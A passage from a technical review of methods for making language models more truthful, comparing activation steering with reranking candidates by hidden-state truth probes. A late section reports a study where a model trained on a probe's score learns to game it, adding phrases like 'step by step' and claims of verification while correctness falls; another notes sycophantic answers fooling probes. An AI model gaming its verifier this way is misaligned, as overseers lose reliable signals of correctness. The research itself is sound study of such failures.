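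TA can rise even when a model gives fewer correct answers. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, for a TA of 50. If a selector replaces 40 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones with "I have no comment", accuracy falls to 45% but truthfulness rises to 90%, and TA becomes √(90 × 45) ≈ 64. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that LITO loses some accuracy in exchange for truthfulness, though its accuracy stayed within 5% of ITI's in 16 of the 20 cases. The LITO results are therefore stronger evidence that hidden states help a system decide when to decline to answer than that they help it pick the correct answer from five candidates.

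Over a whole test set, a method of this kind can be more accurate than any fixed steering strength it chooses from. The researchers write that it cannot be more accurate than the individual answers it works with, but that limit holds only for each question. If the model answers only question A correctly at strength 5 and only question B at strength 15, a perfect selector gets both right and is twice as accurate as either fixed strength. The researchers' own observation that different questions need different strengths implies that such a gain is possible.

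Reading the five answers as a sequence helped a little. Replacing the LSTM with a simple layer that judges each answer separately lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. Most of the signal is therefore available from a single answer, as with an ordinary reranking probe.

Part of that signal may reflect the steering itself. Adding αv to a hidden state changes a linear probe's score by αw · v, whatever the answer is. The later layers that LITO reads will also carry some trace of the steering, so the LSTM could learn which steering strengths usually work instead of which answers are true. Running each finished answer through the unsteered model before scoring it would remove this cue.

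LITO's performance also depends on the method that supplies its answers. The researchers repeated the experiment with representation engineering, which adds one direction to a whole layer, and report an average gain of 1.5 points on TruthfulQA over the best fixed strength. That average combines a gain of 7.2 points for GPT2-XL with a loss of 4.3 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which scored below its unsteered version.

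### Steering and selection on the same questions

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compare fixed steering and selection on the same models and questions, but every candidate in their pools comes from a steered model. Subbalakshmi and colleagues compare DoLa with CoCoA, a method that chooses among partial answers from an unsteered model.

CoCoA acts only where several next tokens have similar probabilities. It writes a short continuation from each and averages the hidden states over the continuation's tokens at every layer. Its penalty D measures how much this average changes direction from layer to layer in the middle third of the model, on the assumption that facts which the model recalls well settle early. In the basic version, the continuation with the highest value of

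log p − αD

becomes part of the answer. This resembles the combined rule for reranking, with an untrained measure in place of the scorer.

The researchers' main version, which increases the penalty for improbable continuations, beat DoLa's combined score by 4 to 18 points on all five models, but it did slightly worse than greedy decoding on the two largest Qwen models. Some of the benefit came from looking ahead. For Llama-3.1-8B, comparing continuations without the penalty raised the score from 37.8% to 42.2%, and adding the penalty raised it to 50.2%.

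Neither study uses a trained scorer to rerank finished answers from the unsteered model, so neither shows whether reranking would do better than steering. A direct test would compare three conditions using the same model, questions and amount of computation: a steered greedy answer, a reranked beam of width 5, and a reranked set of five steered answers. It would count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

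### What each approach can repair, and at what cost

Steering has a clear advantage when the correct answer is missing from the pool, as it was for more than half of Gekhman and colleagues' questions. Steering changes the model's probabilities, so an answer the unsteered model would almost never write can become the most probable. It is harder to say how often this happens, because the published scores count good answers after steering without separating new ones from those already in the unsteered model's pool. The Volvo calculation also suggests that answers with very low probability need strong steering, which does the most damage.

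Steering can also make a model lose answers it would have got right. When Wang and colleagues moved ITI from TruthfulQA to TriviaQA, Llama 3's share of truthful answers fell from 64.0% to 58.6%. A reranker can also lose a correct first choice by ranking another candidate above it, but the correct answer is still in the pool, where a better scorer or a smaller λ could recover it. With steering, the designer would have to generate the answer again.

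Selection is less likely than steering to produce nonsensical text. A reranker can return a bad answer, but only one that the model wrote under normal conditions, whereas steering pushes the hidden states into regions that training may never have covered. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues kept the strengths low for representation engineering to avoid nonsensical text. Both approaches risk evasive answers. With selection, "I have no comment" may be one of the candidates, and a scorer trained to reward truthfulness could prefer it. CoCoA raised the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 13.5% to about 22%, a larger increase than DoLa caused.

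Steering takes much less computation than choosing among beam-search candidates. On Llama-3.1-8B, Subbalakshmi and colleagues measured 13.2 milliseconds per token for greedy decoding and 15.7 for DoLa, an increase of 19%. CoCoA compares alternatives only at uncertain points, which kept its time to 17.4 milliseconds. LITO takes five times as long as ITI if it generates its answers one after another, and a beam of width 5 requires a similar amount of computation. Retrieval-augmented decoding requires less generation but needs storage, and 100 TruthfulQA examples take up 12 gigabytes.

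Reranking also makes the user wait longer, because a reranker can't show anything until it has compared the finished candidates, while a steered model can display each token as it writes. The delay hardly matters for a one-word answer such as "Canberra", but it could be the main practical reason to steer when the answer is a long explanation.

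## Does the scorer detect truth or something that accompanies it?

A scorer learns from answers marked right or wrong, and any difference between the two groups can help it predict the marks. If correct answers in the training data tend to be shorter, a scorer that measures length will seem to detect truth until it is tested on short false answers. The table lists the main properties a scorer might detect instead of truth, the answers it would misjudge in each case, and a test that would reveal the problem.

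| What the scorer may read | Answers it would misjudge | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | false answers that the model finds highly probable | compare the scorer with token probabilities on the same pools |
| Familiar wording | true answers in unusual words | reword, misspell or translate the answers |
| Length or format | false answers of the usual length and layout | give a second selector only those features |
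| The answer without the question | answers that would be true of something else | remove the question and score the answer again |
| The labeller's habits | answers that the labeller marks wrongly | have an independent grader mark the same answers |

A scorer may respond to several of these cues at once, as well as to truth. It can also choose well while relying on a cue, as long as that cue continues to accompany correct answers.

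### Length and format

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* includes a direct test of surface features. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. It answered artificial logic questions about whether a statement was true, false or unknown, given a few facts and rules. A probe then picked one of four sampled answers to each question. A comparison selector used no hidden states, only the answer's length, a length ratio, whether the answer contained a final-answer line, and whether it had hit the token limit.

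The table counts correct choices on held-out questions whose four answers included both right and wrong ones.

| Pool | Questions | Random choice (expected) | Surface features | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four answers as sampled | 39 | 23.0 | 35 | 34 |
| Four answers, all readable | 32 | 20.7 | 24 | 27 |

In the first pool, both the probe and the surface features did far better than chance. This is because 34 of the 39 groups contained an answer from which the grading program could not extract a final choice, usually because the model had run out of tokens. In 26 of those groups, avoiding the unreadable answer guaranteed a correct pick.

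The second pool consisted of new samples, drawn until every question had four readable answers. The surface selector's advantage over chance fell from 12 questions to about 3, and the probe's from 11 to about 6. The probe may therefore detect something beyond format, but its lead over the surface selector was only three questions, with a 95% interval from −6 to +25 percentage points. This is too uncertain to show whether the hidden states helped.

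A control like this covers only the features its designer thought of. A broader control is to train a second classifier on all the visible text. In another test, the study compared pairs of answers to the same question after only 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated a conclusion. The probe scored the answer that ended up correct higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. A simple classifier that weighted the words in the same text did so in 75%.

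Timing seems to explain much of this result. On a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer was going to reach its conclusion first, and 52% of the time otherwise. It may have been detecting that the model was about to answer too early. That cue is useful in logic problems, where rushing to an answer causes errors, but it would not help a scorer choose between "Sydney." and "Canberra."

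If a text classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's performance is not evidence that the hidden states add anything to the text. The probe could still be detecting truth, since a careful reader can find mistakes in written reasoning. Results differ between tasks, and the text-only scorer that Li and Zhu trained on mathematics barely beat chance when comparing answers to the same question. One-word factual answers give a text classifier less information, but it could still learn which names are often correct, as Youssef and colleagues' scorer apparently did.

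### Mistakes in the labels and in TruthfulQA

The same looped-model study shows how a grading rule can change what a probe learns. On GSM8K, 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a 224-token limit, while 94.2% of the readable answers were correct with a 448-token limit. Many of the supposed errors under the shorter limit were therefore unfinished solutions, and a probe trained on those labels could score well by predicting which solutions would exceed the limit.

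Human-written answer options can contain similar clues. In the original multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, several false options may repeat one misconception. If three options for the broken-mirror question mention bad luck and one mentions broken glass, a program can answer correctly just by picking the odd one out. The benchmark's makers responded in January 2025 with a version that offers one true and one false option, which prevents this shortcut but does not remove the surface clues that *Judging by the Cover* found.

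If a probe learns these clues from TruthfulQA's options, they will also raise its score on other TruthfulQA options. Splitting the questions into training and test sets does not prevent this, because the same writing habits appear in both. A fairer test would apply the probe to answers the model generated, with a grader that did not supply the training labels. A control trained on the options alone would show how much of the original score the clues could explain.

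### The model's confidence

If a probe measured only confidence, the model's token probabilities would work just as well without training. A probe usually does better than those probabilities on questions like the ones in its training data. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* compares probes with a common measure of confidence, the lowest token score in each answer. The table gives the AUC on four sets of factual questions.

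| Questions | Llama-3-8B, lowest token score | Llama-3-8B, probe | Mistral-7B, lowest token score | Mistral-7B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| HotpotQA | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Natural Questions | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

On PopQA, the probe provides little or no information beyond confidence. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, it clearly uses other information, but some of that may be the difficulty of the question, which doesn't help in choosing among candidates.

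The probes' lead over confidence mostly disappears when the task changes. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on ten datasets, ranging from trivia and film roles to arithmetic, pronouns and the sentiment of film reviews, and tested each probe on the other datasets. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, most of the AUCs were above 0.5, but they were rarely higher than the AUC of a simple confidence measure, the lowest token score within the exact answer. AUCs above 0.5 are therefore not enough to show a general truth signal.

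Even this comparison overstated the probes' usefulness for reranking, because Orgad and colleagues counted an AUC of 0.2 as 0.8. They reasoned that a reversed signal is still informative, but a reranker that used it would favor wrong answers.

Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills. They transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the film questions, which all require the model to recall facts, and among several tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several separate notions of truth. For reranking, the result supports training a scorer on one set of factual questions and using it on another, provided it still beats token probability there. It gives little reason to expect the same scorer to choose arithmetic answers well.

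### Answers scored without their questions

A scorer for factual answers has to relate the answer to the question. The answer "Sydney" is false if the question asks for Australia's capital but true if it asks for the country's largest city. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* tested whether probes make this connection, using 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers blocked the model's attention to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", and checked whether the probe's classification of the answer changed. It changed for some answers, which they call question-anchored, and stayed the same for the rest, which they call answer-anchored. Blocking randomly chosen question words had almost no effect, so the changes did not come simply from interfering with the model's attention.

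They then removed the question and ran only the answer through the model. The probe's scores shifted substantially for the question-anchored answers but hardly moved for the answer-anchored ones. So in the answer-anchored cases, the probe's scores depended on something in the answer itself, which could be an unusual name or an awkward phrase. A scorer that worked this way would give "Sydney." the same score for both questions about Australia.

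The answer-anchored cases more often involved obscure subjects, and the model answered them less accurately. The probe can apparently use the link between question and answer when the model has stored the fact well, but otherwise relies on the answer's own features. This is a problem for reranking, which is most useful on questions the model tends to get wrong.

The researchers could partly correct for it. They used a second probe to predict from the hidden states which kind of case an answer was, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.93 in the three models they report. They then trained a separate truth probe for each kind and weighted the probes by this prediction, which raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.04 on the datasets in the table above. They measured error detection across questions, so the effect on choosing among candidates for the same question is unknown. A designer can still use the simpler test,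 scoring each candidate with and without its question. If removing the question never changes the candidates' ranking on the development set, the scorer is probably not detecting truth.

### Familiar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how far the truth signal depends on wording. They altered statements from four datasets, including TruthfulQA and Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences, without changing whether the statements were true. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, or changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*.

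Most earlier studies trained a probe on normal text and tested it on something different, so a failure might just mean that the probe had learned the wrong direction. Haller and colleagues also trained new probes on the altered statements. If a new probe fails too, the hidden states themselves must separate true statements from false ones less clearly.

With Llama 3.1 8B, probes had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original true and false sentences, but the AUC fell as the altered text became less probable under the model. The model's own verification of the statements also got worse, so the problem was not specific to probes. The decline was steepest in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the ten models, and there was almost none in Gemma-3 4B. The decline was about as steep for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

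Translation lowered the AUC sharply even though it did not make the text less probable, so unfamiliarity can't be the only cause. The probe may also lose its signal on statements with typos because the model only partly understands them. The experiment shows that the signal is fragile, but the probe could still be detecting truth.

Reranking avoids some of this problem because the model wrote every candidate and gave it a fairly high probability. But users' questions are less predictable, and a scorer that works on tidy benchmark questions may do worse when people misspell names or write in another language. A designer can check this by altering the development questions in these ways and generating new candidate pools.

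### The case for a shared truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023) argue in *The Geometry of Truth* that large models do encode truth in a general form. They looked for a single direction in the hidden states of LLaMA-2 models that separates true statements from false ones across topics and sentence types. They used simple statements about cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words.

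Adding the word "not" to a statement can separate its truth from its probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", a model still assigns a higher probability to "France" than to any other country, although "France" makes the statement false. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between truth and log-probability was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about translations. A probe that measured only the text's probability would therefore rank many false statements above true ones.

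Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on one dataset could classify statements from others. They also gave a model the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced some of its hidden states with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing the states at the end of the sentence moved the model's output towards "TRUE". This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the model uses information stored at that point to label the statement.

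The direction is the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements, as in some steering methods, so it depends on which statements are averaged. In ordinary sentences about cities, true statements tend to pair closely associated words, such as Paris and France, which often appear in the same texts. In negated sentences, such a pair makes the statement false. Averaging over both kinds of sentence cancels the association and leaves more of whatever else distinguishes true statements from false ones, which may be truth itself. This suggests training a reranking scorer on questions where the most closely associated answer is sometimes right, like "Paris" for the capital of France, and sometimes wrong, like "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

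The layer also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain factual statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But when probes from layers 4 to 10 were tested on negated statements, their AUC was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both kinds. Comparing layers only on plain statements would therefore have given no reason to avoid layer 4.

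Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer an explanation of why a model would learn such a direction. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements appeared with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so working out whether the earlier statements are true helps to predict the next one. The model first memorised individual facts and then, over a much longer period, came to separate true from false along a line. Experiments with larger pretrained models fitted the same pattern.

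In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides. They built sets of statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction or as a matter of ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the others. But it did little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them.

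Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side, and that a probe trained on one kind of data picks up a mixture of both. A probe's failure to transfer to other data therefore doesn't prove that a general direction is missing. The joint probe's success is weaker evidence for a general direction than it seems, because the probe was trained on examples of every type, and a weighted sum can combine separate signals that each work on one dataset. They tried to address this by removing directions one at a time, and found several that each worked across all the domains.

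Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Marks and Tegmark deliberately used statements that their models were very likely to understand, while Orgad and colleagues used the models' own mistakes on varied tasks. Reranking is like the second case, because the false candidates are answers to which the model itself assigned high probability, and the model may not have stored the correct fact.

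The failure on answers that agree with the user also matters for choosing among candidates. If someone asks, "I'm a geographer and I'm sure it's Sydney, but what is the capital of Australia?", the user's claim will influence the candidates, and an ordinary truth probe may not reject those that agree with it. The training that turns a base model into a chat assistant seems to make the problem worse. Probes trained on the other types of truth reached an AUC of 0.74 on these answers in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The obvious remedy is to add such examples to the scorer's training data, since the jointly trained probe could detect them.

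### What happens under selection pressure

A scorer that relies partly on a cue that accompanies truth can be useful at first, then fail when a system optimizes strongly for high scores. How badly it fails depends on whether the system only chooses among existing answers or also changes the model that writes them.

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, tried both with the same probe. Their study was a student project for a Stanford course, and the main experiments used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, in which the model must write an equation that combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can check every equation exactly, so the students could see when the probe was wrong.

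The probe read the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning and had an AUC of 0.98. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 samples raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. The students then trained the model further with the probe's score as the reward, adjusting the model's weights to produce text that the probe scored higher. After 100 steps, the average probe score had risen from 0.45 to 0.99, while the checking program's average score had fallen from 0.572 to 0.321. The checking program's average seems to include partial credit of 0.1 for readable but wrong equations. The share of correct first equations fell further, from 55.0% to 23.6%.

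In a second run, which began with a less accurate version of the model, the students identified the cue. They counted seven stylistic markers, including "let me", "step by step" and statements that the answer had been verified. At least three of these markers appeared in 15% of the normally trained model's texts and in all of the probe-trained model's texts. For the numbers 97, 11 and 46 and the target 62, the normally trained model wrote (97 − 46 + 11), which is correct. The probe-trained model began "Let me analyze this step by step" and ended with an equation that used 97 twice.

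The same figures show why selecting from a frozen model is safer. In the normal model, a crude scorer that checks only for three or more markers would on average have helped slightly, because about 67% of the texts with that many markers were correct, compared with 61% of all texts. After training on the probe's score, every text had the markers and only 8% were correct. Training had made the model produce the markers whether or not the text was correct, so they no longer indicated correctness. A reranker doesn't change the model, so the connection its scorer learned remains.

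Selection also limits how often an exploit can reach the user, because the exploit must first appear among the candidates. With 16 random samples, an exploit that appears in 1% of texts can reach the user at most 15% of the time, however high its score. Training has no comparable limit, because each step can make the exploit more common in the next. The limit on selection is weaker for common cues, since one that appears in 15% of texts could appear in up to 93% of the chosen answers. Beam search needs a separate check, because a false answer with a high probability will be among the candidates every time.

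Guided search falls between these cases because it applies the scorer repeatedly. So does training the language model on the reranker's chosen answers, which would bring back the pressure that a frozen model avoids. Yeung and Ramaswamy tested a milder version in which the probe picked four of eight samples for training but the checking program still set the reward. Accuracy did not collapse, but the 1.5-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance under their stricter analysis. Setting the reward this way requires an independent check of correctness, which is easy to provide for arithmetic but much harder for open questions.

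### When the model has learned the falsehood

A scorer can pass every test for surface cues and still prefer a false answer, because the language model may have learned that answer as a fact. If most of the training text about Australia called Sydney the capital, the hidden states for "Sydney." might look just like those for a true answer. Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation makes this plausible. Their model learned to separate true from false statements because true statements often appeared together, so a misconception that often appears among accurate statements could be grouped with the true ones.

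These cases are hard to distinguish from a weak scorer's errors. One way to look for them is to take questions where the model gives the same wrong answer in all 30 samples, add the true answer by hand, and score both. If the true answer scores higher, the hidden states carry useful information and the problem is in generation, as with "Volvo Buses". If probes from many layers, trained on different data, all score the false answer higher, the model has probably learned the falsehood, though another probe might still find a signal that these missed.

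Correct labels only partly solve the problem. A probe trained on many popular misconceptions could learn that familiar sayings tend to be false. It would then reject the misconceptions even though the model hadn't learned the facts, but it would also reject familiar sayings that are true. Correcting a learned falsehood reliably requires evidence from outside the model, such as a retrieved document. Without that evidence, a probe that more accurately detects what the model represents as true will choose "Sydney." more often.
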